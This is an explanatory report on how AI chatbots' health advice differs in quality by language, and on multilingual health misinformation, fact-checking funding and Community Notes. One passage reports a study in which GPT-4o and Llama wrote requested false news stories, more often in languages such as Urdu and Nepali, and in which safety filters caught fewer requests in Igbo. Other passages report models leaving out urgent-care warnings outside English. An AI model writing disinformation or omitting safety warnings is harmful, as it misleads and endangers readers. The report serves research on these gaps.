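# Language gaps in AI health advice and the people most exposed to them

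## What is a language gap in AI health advice?

A language gap in AI health advice is a difference in the quality or safety of a large language model's answers when people ask it the same health question in different languages. Large language models are the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People ask these chatbots about symptoms, medicines and test results in many languages, but most safety testing is still done in English. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. The strongest models of 2026 show little difference between languages on many tests, but small models that run on an ordinary computer can be mostly right in English and mostly wrong in a language such as Hausa.

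### One question in several languages

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a feverish child. For a family in Britain, a good answer would resemble the National Health Service's public guidance, *High temperature (fever) in children*. Most fevers pass at home within one to four days. The parent should offer plenty of fluids, can give paracetamol or ibuprofen if the child is distressed, and must not give aspirin to anyone under 16. The parent should call the 111 advice line if a baby under three months has a temperature of 38C or more. They should call 999 at once if a child has a stiff neck, a rash that does not fade under a glass, or difficulty breathing, or is hard to wake.

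An answer like that has many parts, and a model can get any of them right in one language and wrong in another. The most obvious example is wrong content. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the 128 answers against Nigeria's national guidelines, which, for example, rule out the older drug chloroquine for the deadliest kind of malaria. Five were small local models, which have a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and run on ordinary hardware without a network connection. They did well in English but were often wrong or harmful in Hausa. The sixth, a frontier model (one of the most capable available), stayed close to the guidelines in both languages. The study is small, so the contrast between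 the two kinds of model is more reliable than any single score.

An answer can also be accurate but leave out a necessary warning. One of the malaria questions in the Hausa study described a child who could not drink, a recognised danger sign, and the correct reply was to send the child for urgent care. A fluent reply that covered only medicines and rest would still fail the child. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes tests the group ran in 2025 with the nonprofit Taraaz, in which linguists found this kind of omission. In one scenario, a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss explains that they cannot see a doctor because they have no immigration papers. In English, Google's Gemini sometimes withheld a list of herbal remedies, said the symptoms were serious and advised professional care. It never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish. The underlying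 dataset, Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), covers three models that their makers have since replaced, so it shows that such omissions can happen but not how often they happen now.

An answer can also be worded so badly that a parent cannot use it. *HealMed* (2026) tested ten models' free-form answers to health questions in nine languages, using translations that bilingual medical experts had checked and revised. An AI judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) found problems with medical terms in 50.0% of the Swahili answers and 64.2% of the Zulu ones, and major fluency faults in 39.6% and 52.7%. Fewer answers got low safety scores (16.6% and 22.5%), which suggests that the models gave badly written answers more often than dangerous ones. However, eight of the ten models were open or medically specialised, and the two proprietary ones did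 much better.

Sometimes a model replies partly or wholly in the wrong language. In *HealMed*, this happened in 17.0% of answers meant to be in Swahili and 30.9% of those meant to be in Zulu. In the Hausa study, a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, answered a substantial minority of Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language spoken on the other side of Africa.

The last way an answer can fail is harder to spot because nothing in the text looks wrong. The NHS guidance, even in flawless Hausa, becomes risky advice for a parent in northern Nigeria. Fever is a common early symptom of malaria, and WHO's *Malaria* (2025) warns that the falciparum form can progress to severe illness and death within 24 hours if untreated. Children under five account for about three quarters of malaria deaths in WHO's African Region. The WHO's *Global Malaria Programme* therefore recommends a prompt test for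 every suspected case and treatment within 24 hours of the fever starting. A parent who waits a few days for the temperature to come down, as British parents reasonably do, may miss that window, and the NHS 111 line can't help them.

In that last case, the country matters, and language is only a clue to it. An English-speaking parent in Lagos needs the malaria advice just as much, and a Hausa-speaking parent in London needs the NHS version. *HealMed* found advice that did not suit the patient's demographic group in under 3% of answers. But its questions and reference answers started out in English, so it was probably poorly suited to detecting advice meant for another country.

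Parents are also more likely to act on a fluent mistake than on gibberish, because gibberish is easy to recognize. A fluent mistake can injure someone who follows it, but it is harder to judge whether an unusable answer is harmful. The two raters in the Hausa study disagreed about harm on 22 answers, nearly all of them broken or evasive replies to an emergency, because one rater judged the content of the text and the other its likely consequences. Gabriel and colleagues decided to count an unusable answer as harmful only if the question describes an emergency. That rule is sensible, but other studies define harm differently, so their harm rates are not interchangeable.

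### How a chatbot differs from a search engine

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It builds its reply to the question about the feverish child one piece at a time. Developers train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so it responds like an adviser instead of simply continuing the parent's sentence. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, not in pages it could look up.

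A search engine finds and ranks pages that already exist. The parent can see that one comes from a health service and another from a shop selling supplements, and weigh them accordingly. A chatbot writes a new text, which can sound equally confident whether the training data on the subject was rich or thin. Search engines and chatbots now overlap more than they did. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* notes that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are increasingly integrated into widely used search engines. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up documents and base their answers on them.

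Web searches also have a language gap. *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* compared the two kinds of source in English and Romanian and found that the English websites covered autism more completely. Chatbots were as accurate as the websites when asked a single broad question. They scored higher when asked about one item at a time, particularly in Romanian. The researchers urge caution about comparing such different sources. Still, a parent who gets a worse chatbot answer in Romanian than in English may be getting a better answer than Romanian websites would give.

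Researchers call a language higher-resource if models have plenty of digital text and labelled data to learn from, and lower-resource if they have little of either. Labelled data is text to which people have attached the right answer or category. *HealMed* classes English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese as higher-resource and Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) counts Bengali, Malay, Swahili, Urdu, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu as low-resource, but it classes Thai as high-resource. On *HealMed*'s multiple-choice and logic questions, models' scores in Thai were close to those in Japanese and Chinese and well above those in Swahili and Zulu, which fits the second classification better. The dividing line is therefore partly a matter of convention. It also doesn't follow the number of speakers, since Bengali is classed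 as low-resource but has far more speakers than German.

### Misinformation and model error

Misinformation is false claims that circulate among people, while a model error is a false answer that a model produces on request. The difference matters because a fact-check is a published assessment of whether a specific public claim is true. Thousands of people may see the same false post about a fever cure, and a fact-checker can rebut it once for all of them. A chatbot's mistake usually reaches one parent in a private conversation, and the next parent may get a different mistake or none.

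But each can feed the other. Chatbots learn partly from question-and-answer forums and social media, as researchers who audited five chatbots point out in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. A false claim that people repeat often enough can end up in what a model has learned. A user's question can also contain the false claim. The Hausa study included a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months and asks whether it is all right to stop treatment. A model that agrees turns a common misunderstanding into personal medical advice. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early is a main driver of resistance to rifampicin, a key tuberculosis drug.

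A chatbot's errors can also spread when someone forwards its answer to a family group or posts it on a website, and a later model may train on them. The five-chatbot audit warns that chatbots could amplify misinformation in this way if nobody oversees them. The audit scored answers but did not track what readers did with them, so it doesn't show how often errors are shared and end up in later models.

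### How many people ask, and how good the English answers are

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 23, 2026). The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Both figures count people rather than questions, and they cover only one company's product. They include everything from reading a lab result to planning a healthier routine, so most of these conversations are probably not urgent. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put healthcare at more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. The July announcement has no breakdown by language, but if one in a hundred of those 300 million people asked in a lower-resource language, that would be three million people a week.

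Chatbots also give poor health advice in English, so any language gap has to be measured from that baseline. For an audit published in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each field rated the answers. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly steer a lay reader without professional guidance towards ineffective treatment or harm. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions, the kind a worried parent would normally ask.

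The result made headlines, but it is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. According to PsyPost, the audit tested ChatGPT 3.5, a model from November 2022. The researchers also worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced NOHARM, a newer and more demanding benchmark. Its 100 cases, plus 1,000 variants, were built from written consultations in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by whether the expected benefit outweighed the harm. A model could fail by recommending something harmful (an error of commission) or by not recommending something the patient needed (an error of omission). Testing ran into June 2026 and covered 20 notable language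 models and four clinical AI tools. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model tested.

The questions in NOHARM come from doctors, so the rates do not carry over to a parent's question about fever. The automated grader also often marked an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. Even so, the pattern of omissions is worrying because it means that a missing warning is already the typical serious failure in English, before any translation.

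The English evidence on patients' questions is patchier. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation by physicians that found unsafe answers in 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a narrower study of a wrist injury, tested recent systems including ChatGPT 5.5. Eight of the 44 answers in the study contained something inaccurate or misleading, though none met its criterion for potentially harmful advice. These percentages can't establish a trend because "problematic", "unsafe" and "potential for severe harm" measure different things.

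### Why a small gap can still be a bad result

Researchers usually measure a language gap with a paired audit, in which they ask the same model the same questions in two or more languages and compare the answers. An audit can measure correctness (whether the answers agree with a reference answer or a named medical guideline) and consistency (whether the model gives the same medical content when someone repeats the question or asks it in another language). A model that gives the same wrong answers in every language is consistent and has no language gap.

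*HerHealthEval* (2026) tested models on women's health messages in English, French and Arabic, including on triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care and where. Before any extra training, one model wrongly labelled as routine 72% of the English cases that called for a doctor, compared with 63% in French and 64% in Arabic. After the researchers retrained it on material in all three languages, the English figure barely changed, but the model missed about 173 of 174 such cases in French and Arabic. Its French and Arabic answers agreed 99% of the time because it labelled nearly everything routine.

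## How does health misinformation differ from one language to another?

Some false health claims spread worldwide, but most false claims that fact-checkers record appear in only one language. When researchers compare health posts in two languages, the clearest differences are in who posts, what people worry about and which apps carry the messages. Researchers find it much harder to establish whether one language has more false posts than another. Since false claims can reach chatbots through training data and users' questions, a chatbot is probably exposed to a different mix of them in each language.

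### How false claims cross languages

In March 2020 a fact-checker in Spain rebutted the claim that a diet rich in alkaline foods can eliminate the coronavirus. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (Singh, Bontcheva and Scarton, 2021) traced the same claim to Indonesia and the United States in April, Turkey in September and Brazil in December. It appeared on Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, sometimes as text and sometimes as an image. Each time, a local fact-checker rebutted it again in another language.

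Of 10,381 fact-checks of COVID-19 claims that members of the International Fact-Checking Network published in 2020, 1,070 (about 10%) covered a claim similar to one that a different organisation had already checked. False medical advice made up 33% of these repeats, and no other category passed 13%. That may simply reflect how much false medical advice was circulating in 2020. But home remedies are probably also easy to translate and pass on, because people can understand them without knowing a country's politics.

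A much larger study, *Lost in translation* (2025), covers every topic and analyses 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages. *Lost in Translation Multilingual Misinformation & Its Evolution* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers matched fact-checks of the same claim across languages. They ran each claim through LaBSE, a model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers. Its makers trained it partly on pairs of translated sentences, so sentences with the same meaning get similar lists whatever their language. The researchers scored each pair of claims by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction, and linked any pair that scored above 0.875.

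These links can form chains. If claim A matches B and B matches C, all three count as versions of one claim, even if A and C aren't much alike. To check the method, the team read the two least similar claims in each of 100 groups of linked claims. In seven groups, the two were about different things, which is a good result given that the team compared only the least similar pairs.

In the published version, fact-checkers had examined 10.26% of the claims more than once, and 32.26% of those repeated claims appeared in more than one language. This suggests that only about 3% of all the claims appeared in more than one language. The figure depends heavily on the cut-off for a match. In the earlier version, the share of fact-checks with any match fell from about 32% at a cut-off of 0.8 to about 7% at 0.9.

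The share of claims that cross languages is probably higher than the study could detect. A claim counts as crossing only if fact-checkers write about it in both languages, and many languages have few fact-checkers. *Lost in translation* also found that claims change more when they move between languages, so a fixed cut-off is more likely to miss a translated version than a copy in the original language.

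Even so, language limits how far claims spread. To test this, Quelle and colleagues kept the links between claims but reassigned their languages at random, in proportion to how common each language was. The real groups of linked claims stayed within a single language significantly more often than the shuffled ones. One likely reason is that people mostly read and share posts in their own language. Another is that many false claims concern local matters. Words such as "school", "law" and "government" were typical of claims that stayed in one language. Vaccines sold worldwide, by contrast, worry people in many countries, and "Pfizer" was nearly three times as common in claims that crossed languages.

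A claim can also spread between languages within one country. "Gandhi" and "Delhi" were among the words most typical of claims in several languages, which suggests that some claims moved between the languages of India. Of the claims that crossed from one language to another, 80.7% stayed within one language family, but a family can be very broad. The Indo-European family, for example, includes English, Spanish and Hindi.

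### The same disease, different posts

Fact-checks cover only the claims that someone chose to check, so they don't show what people post about a disease overall. *Analysis of Breast Cancer Information on Facebook Using Neural Network–Based Topic Modeling* (Muralidharan, Soto-Vasquez and colleagues, 2025) covers 243,032 English and 96,334 Spanish posts about breast cancer from May 2023 to May 2024, which were sorted by topic using software. Both languages had many posts about mammograms, pink-ribbon events and support for patients.

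The sources were less alike. In English, nonprofit pages published the largest share of posts (14.7%), followed by hospitals. In Spanish, media companies published the largest share (21.9%), and nonprofits published only 3.2%. Among the 1% of posts that drew the most likes, comments and shares, breast cancer charities led in English. The leading pages in Spanish included a food and drinks company and the governor of a Mexican state, though each of these two accounted for less than 2% of the popular posts.

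One important difference in the advice was that Spanish posts put more emphasis on breast self-examination, with one telling women to do it every month from the age of 20. US experts no longer recommend routine self-examination, but it remains recommended practice in parts of Latin America. The same post could therefore be out of date for a Spanish speaker in Texas but match official advice for one in another country. The study did not separate posts by country or rate them as true or false, so it shows who is posting and about what, but not which language's posts are more accurate.

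Aleksandric, Dangal and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the Cultural Nuances in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, tried to count misinformation in 12,395 English and 1,123 Spanish Facebook posts from 2021 and 2022 about COVID-19 vaccines. All the posts came from public pages and groups with an audience in Tarrant County, Texas, where about 30% of residents are Hispanic. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label each post's topics, its attitude to vaccination and whether it contained misinformation.

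Posts that discouraged vaccination focused on different topics in English and Spanish. Nearly half of the English posts mentioned the government, compared with 9% of the 70 Spanish posts. Side effects came up in 19% of the Spanish posts and about 6% of the English ones, and 34% of the Spanish posts were about the health system. A public health campaign that answered only complaints about government would therefore have left most of the Spanish posts unanswered.

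The study appears to show that misinformation was more common in Spanish posts than in English ones. GPT-4 labeled 3.7% of English posts as misinformation in 2021 and 6.0% in 2022, compared with 4.5% and 10.1% of Spanish posts. But the 10.1% is only 14 of 139 posts, and the labels are unreliable. When a person checked a sample of 50 posts in each language, GPT-4's misinformation label was right for 74% of the English posts and 70% of the Spanish ones.

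A more serious problem is that GPT-4 was probably flagging posts that people would have let through. Before using it, the team labelled random samples of 185 English and 189 Spanish posts by hand and found no misinformation in either. If GPT-4's rates were right, those samples should have contained about seven misinformation posts in English and ten in Spanish. The study is therefore better evidence of a difference in the worries the posts raised than in how truthful they were.

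In *Fact-Checking Cancer Information on Social Media in Japan*, Kureyama, Terada and colleagues (2023) started from nearly 70,000 Japanese-language tweets that mentioned cancer in August and September 2022 and selected the 100 most liked that gave information about the disease. Two doctors specializing in cancer judged that 44 of the 100 contained misinformation. They counted a tweet as harmful if at least one of them thought it probably or definitely was, and 31 were. The harmful tweets most often discouraged something people needed, such as chemotherapy or the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer.

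Some of these claims make sense only in Japan. The most popular false claim was that the country has many cancer deaths because it imports surplus and discarded cancer drugs from the United States. Doubts about the HPV vaccine also had a local history, as Japan's health ministry suspended its active recommendation of the vaccine from 2013 to 2022 after unconfirmed reports of unusual symptoms.

The study behind the 44% figure had no English tweets for comparison, so it does not show that misinformation is more common in Japanese than in English. The researchers borrowed their method from an earlier study in which 32.5% of 200 popular posts about four common cancers contained misinformation, as Muralidharan and colleagues note. Kureyama and colleagues call the level in Japan comparable to that in English-speaking countries, which seems fair given that the two studies drew on different platforms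 and cancers.

### What private messages hide

Many people get health advice from relatives and friends in messaging apps, where researchers can't easily observe it. *Social Media Use and Misinformation Among Asian Americans During COVID-19* (Chong, Ali and colleagues, 2022) reviews research and news reports about Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese and South Asian Americans. It describes WeChat, a Chinese app with private group chats and news feeds, as the main place where Chinese Americans, particularly those born abroad, shared information about the pandemic.

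Some messages on WeChat advised people to drink hot water and avoid cold food. A rumour also spread there that Moderna's vaccine worked better than Pfizer's. People asked about it at webinars in Mandarin and Cantonese, and according to anecdotal reports, some considered waiting until they could get Moderna. Korean Americans shared advice on KakaoTalk to drink hot water every 15 minutes or eat garlic and curry powder. Among South Asian Americans, messages on WhatsApp and Facebook played on religious concerns by claiming that vaccines contained pork or beef products. The review had no sample of messages, so we can't tell from it how common any of these claims were.

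People outside a private chat cannot easily find out what health misinformation spreads in it. Both Facebook studies in English and Spanish relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed researchers public posts but not conversations between friends. A message forwarded to a family group leaves no public count of who read it. Researchers mostly see the messages that users choose to share, for example by sending them to a fact-checker's tipline, a number people can message about a doubtful claim. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* that earlier work found different tiplines had few users in common and new users kept sending in claims nobody had reported before. A great deal of misinformation probably never reaches any tipline.

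This blind spot is also larger for some languages than others. The Washington Post's *Latinos Who Use Spanish-Language Social Media Get More Misinformation* (2022) describes an online survey of 2,636 Latinos in the United States and about 1,000 other people. Among respondents, 53% of Latinos and 14% of White people used WhatsApp, as did 70% of Latinos who mainly speak Spanish. Comparing public Facebook posts in the two languages therefore probably misses more of what Spanish speakers read.

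### Why counting false posts is not enough

We could count every false post and still not know how many people saw them. Suppose 10 of 100 posts about fever are false. If each false post gets 10 views and each accurate one gets 1,000, the false posts get only about 0.1% of the views. If the view counts are swapped, the false posts get about 92% of the views.

The Japanese tweets suggest that the second case is more worrying. The median tweet with misinformation had 29 retweets, compared with 7.5 for factual tweets. But half of the 100 most liked tweets had fewer than 80 likes, so even the most popular posts on a subject do not always reach a large audience.

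Amarasinghe and colleagues tried to get closer to what people see by weighting their sample by views. They studied posts on health and other subjects from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in spring 2025. They picked posts at random, but a post with 10,000 views was ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 1,000. Professional fact-checkers then labelled about 3,000 posts in each language.

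This is a better design than a simple count, but the results still depend on how the researchers find the posts. Only LinkedIn supplied random samples. On the other platforms, the team had to search for about 100 keywords per language, and they found that the choice of keywords could add more uncertainty than sampling error. The same problem affects any comparison between languages, because if one language's search terms happen to catch more rumours, that language will appear to have more misinformation.

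Seeing a false claim also doesn't mean believing it. The survey of Latinos comes closer to measuring belief, though it asked a political question: who had received more votes in the 2020 US presidential election. Among Latinos who relied on Spanish-language social media for news, 40% wrongly believed that Donald Trump had received more votes than Joe Biden, compared with 31% of those who relied on English-language social media. The association remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and the language people generally used. UC San Diego's *Spanish-Language Social Media Increases Latinos’ Vulnerability to Misinformation* reports the same pattern for false political narratives.

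Despite its title, the university's notice can't establish that Spanish-language social media caused these beliefs. People who already distrusted the election result may have preferred certain sources, or something the survey did not measure may have influenced both their beliefs and their choice of sources. Someone who is wrong about an election may also be well informed about vaccines. In the survey that The Washington Post describes, 53% of Latinos said they relied heavily on social media for information about COVID-19, compared with 34% of White respondents, but the survey did not test whether what they learned there was true.

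### False stories written by AI

Until recently, spreading a false health story in Urdu or Nepali required someone who could write the language. Language models can now write the story, and some comply with such requests more often in these languages than in English. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* with GlobalLies, a set of 440 requests for articles based on real-world false claims. Researchers native to eight regions, from Nigeria to Nepal, collected the claims from local fact-checkers in 2025. The team then translated every request into Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu.

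Most of the examples the researchers give are political, but some involve health claims. One request is for an article stating that an HPV vaccine developed in a particular country causes infertility. Another is for a report of two cases of Marburg virus, a deadly relative of Ebola. By changing the country named, the researchers could also test whether a model was more careful about some places than others.

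Native speakers read the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and recorded whether each model had written the requested false story or refused. Both models complied least often in English. For stories about Cameroon, GPT-4o complied with 77% of requests in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. For stories about Nigeria, Llama complied with 69% in English and 100% in Nepali. GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in the other lower-resource languages. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model may refuse more often in languages it handles poorly.

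Compliance also varied with the country in the story. In a larger test that covered 195 countries, Llama complied with 65.6% of the English requests about the United States and 82.0% of those about Yemen. An AI judge scored these answers, and its scores had matched those of the human readers about 90% of the time.

These rates are high even in English, so the gap between languages is only part of the problem. Both models date from 2024, and the results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026. Khan and colleagues also report their main results by language and country, with no separate rate for health stories. A request to write a false article is also very different from a parent's honest question about a fever, so a model that readily writes propaganda in Urdu could still give sound medical advice in Urdu.

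The researchers also tried two ways of stopping the false stories. The first was to filter requests before they reached the model. Meta's Llama Guard 3, the newest of the three filters they tested, flagged 42.6% of the requests in English and 50.3% in Urdu, but only 9.1% in Igbo. The second was to have the model check the claim against documents it retrieved. This cut the number of false stories by up to 53%, but the benefit varied widely between languages and regions because good sources were much easier to find for some than for others.

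## Why do some languages get so little fact-checking?

Some languages get little fact-checking because the work is expensive and most of the money comes from grants and one company, Meta. Meta has begun to replace professional fact-checkers with volunteers, but a volunteer system needs many active users in each language. Software can copy an existing fact-check onto thousands of similar posts, but it is much less useful in a language where nobody has written one.

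### How much fact-checking exists

The Reporters' Lab at Duke University has tracked fact-checking projects since 2014. Its *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in 116 countries and 70 languages on June 1, 2026. That is more than double the number ten years ago, but down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025, while more than 30 stopped publishing. Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas each lost a few. New projects started in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

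The figure of 70 languages does not measure how much fact-checkers publish in each one, since a single small project is enough to put a language on the list. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, looked up the main language of 185 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. Of these, 59 worked mainly in English, while 24 languages had only one organisation each. Urdu had none, though it has many times more speakers than Danish, which had one. These counts leave out some coverage, because many organisations also publish in a second language.

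There are few direct figures on how much fact-checking is done. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 estimate of about 110,000 fact-checks a year worldwide. Spread evenly over 70 languages, that would be about four a day in each. But in the paper's own collection of claims fact-checked between 2007 and 2024, only 30 languages had at least 100 usable claims. Hausa, Swahili and Zulu are all missing from the collection, though it is incomplete and leaves out claims that depend on a picture or video.

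### Who pays for it

Readers rarely pay for fact-checks. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, a February 2026 survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, 96% put none of their fact-checks behind a paywall. On average, grants supplied 46.2% of their revenue in 2025. Meta, which pays partner organisations to check posts on its platforms, supplied 34.3%, down from 45.5% the year before. More than half got at least half their income from a single source, and only 22.6% called their finances sustainable.

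Both kinds of funding came under pressure in 2025. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the US government ended the work of USAID, its foreign aid agency. The loss of USAID money reduced media spending particularly in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Many of the languages with few fact-checkers are spoken in these regions, so the aid cuts may have harmed fact-checking in those languages more than Meta's decision did. The survey has no results by language that could confirm or rule this out.

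In response, 38.3% of organisations cut full-time staff in 2025, compared with 14.9% in 2024. More than a third of organisations now have five or fewer employees, and a team that small may have no health specialist. The share of organisations that checked any public health claims fell from 95.6% to 86.1%.

Coverage of every topic declined, and climate science fell by almost 20 percentage points, so the fall in health coverage does not mean that fact-checkers turned away from health in particular. The health figure also doesn't show how many checks disappeared, because an organisation that published one health check counts the same as one that published hundreds.

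Some organisations closed altogether, including Logically Facts in Ireland, which stopped publishing after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok. A closure does the most damage where there is no other organisation to take over. If one English-language fact-checker closed, dozens would remain, but 24 languages each have only one certified organisation that works mainly in that language.

### What Meta is changing outside the United States

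Meta still works with professional fact-checkers outside the United States, but their position is less secure than it was. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) cites media reports that Meta renewed its fact-checking contracts for 2026 at reduced funding. Meta funds the Board to review its moderation decisions.

On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to posts, in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Professional fact-checking continues there during the test, and the notes are not yet public. Meta's *Community Notes* page says the company will start publishing notes and move away from fact-checkers once it is confident that the system works well. The page lists no changes for other countries.

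Meta gave no timeline for replacing fact-checking with Community Notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board objected to the change, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checks. Mündges points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026) that Meta has not said what test result would lead it to keep professional fact-checkers.

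Meta offers Community Notes in only six languages: English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. The Oversight Board advised Meta to delay the system in countries whose languages it can't represent properly. So for Hausa or Hindi, the more immediate danger is probably that fact-checkers lose their funding and nothing replaces them.

English speakers can also miss corrections, because Meta limits them by country. Notes that Americans write are visible only in the United States. Elsewhere, according to Mündges, Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. A false health story from an American page could therefore reach an English-speaking parent in Lagos without a correction.

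### How volunteers publish a note

Meta modelled its system on the one that X, formerly Twitter, launched in 2021. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate the note as helpful or unhelpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a "bridging algorithm" places each rater on a spectrum of opinion, based on how they rated earlier notes. X shows the note publicly only if enough raters from different parts of the spectrum find it helpful. Until then, the note stays in a queue, marked as needing more ratings, and X usually locks its status after two weeks.

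This rule makes it harder for one political camp to vote its own notes through, but a good note can also fail because too few people rate it. As an invented example, suppose a note needs five helpful ratings from each of two camps, and one volunteer in 100 rates it. In a language with 10,000 volunteers split evenly, about 50 people from each camp will rate the note. In a language with 200 volunteers, only two people will rate it, so it can't be published however accurate it is.

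Volunteer fact-checking is also hard to start in small languages. On X, new volunteers can't write notes until their ratings have matched the eventual outcomes of several existing notes. Someone who reads only a language in which notes almost never reach an outcome may never be allowed to write one. Meta ignores a volunteer's ratings until they have submitted ten, which is difficult if there are fewer than ten notes in a language they read.

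X tries to compensate with separate versions of the algorithm that make it easier to publish notes in newer and smaller communities. Stewart and colleagues tested this approach using 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025. In languages with more than 1,000 notes, raters found an average of 10.9% of notes helpful, compared with 7.3% in languages with 100 to 999. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no published notes.

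Size matters much less among the bigger languages. X published 24.3% of the 1,818 notes in Serbian but 5.8% of the 5,523 in Polish. A shortage of raters is therefore a good explanation for why almost no notes are published in the smallest languages, but not for every difference between languages.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *New Report* (2025) found that only 1,737 of 1.85 million notes on X, or 0.094%, were in South Asian languages, though South Asia has about 4.9% of X's monthly users. Part of the gap may be because many South Asians post in English and because X did not open the notes system to India until April 2024. The center also found that notes often failed because they had too few raters, or none from an opposing group.

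Spanish shows that a language can catch up. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) analysed notes that volunteers submitted to X up to March 2025. The table compares DDIA's results with those of Stewart and colleagues.

| Period | English notes published | Spanish notes published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.5% | 3.6% | DDIA |
| Early 2025 | 4.9% | 7.1% | DDIA |
| September 2024 to June 2025 | 7.8% | 9.2% | Stewart and colleagues |
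| January 2021 to March 2025 | 7.1% | 4.7% | DDIA |

DDIA's figures for early 2025 are probably too low, because it downloaded the data two days after the last notes came in, before volunteers had time to rate them. Stewart and colleagues waited at least two weeks and got higher rates in both languages. But Spanish was ahead of English in both analyses, so the change looks real. It happened partly because the English rate fell, as volunteers wrote new notes faster than others could rate them.

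It is less clear whether Spanish notes now get enough attention from raters. *DDIA Public Comment to the Meta Oversight Board on Community-Driven Content Moderation* (Braga, 2025) reports that 37% of Spanish notes from 2024 never received a rating, compared with 8% of English ones. For early 2025, DDIA puts the shares at 15% for Spanish and 17% for English. However, it also counts 58,859 unrated Spanish notes, which would be more than a third of all the Spanish notes ever submitted, so the apparent improvement may be an error.

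Even in English, volunteers miss many of the health claims that professionals catch. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a Community Note, compared with 20.5% of the posts AFP had checked on X. Posts without one included false claims about a children's vaccine and the health benefits of nicotine pouches. Meta replied that its volunteers label twice as many posts a day as its US fact-checkers did. Both can be true if volunteers mostly correct other kinds of posts.

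Notes also tend to arrive late. In one study that Mohammadi and colleagues review, notes took 15 hours to appear on average, and by then a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

Raters also approve volunteers' notes more often when the notes cite a professional fact-check. Stewart and colleagues found that raters approved 12.7% of the notes that cited a certified fact-checker and 8.1% of the others. The fact-checks may not be the cause, since volunteers who cite them may write better notes anyway. Only 3.2% of notes cited a certified fact-checker. Among those not in English, about three in ten linked to an organisation that works mainly in another language, which is little help to a reader who doesn't know that language.

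### What automated moderation has changed

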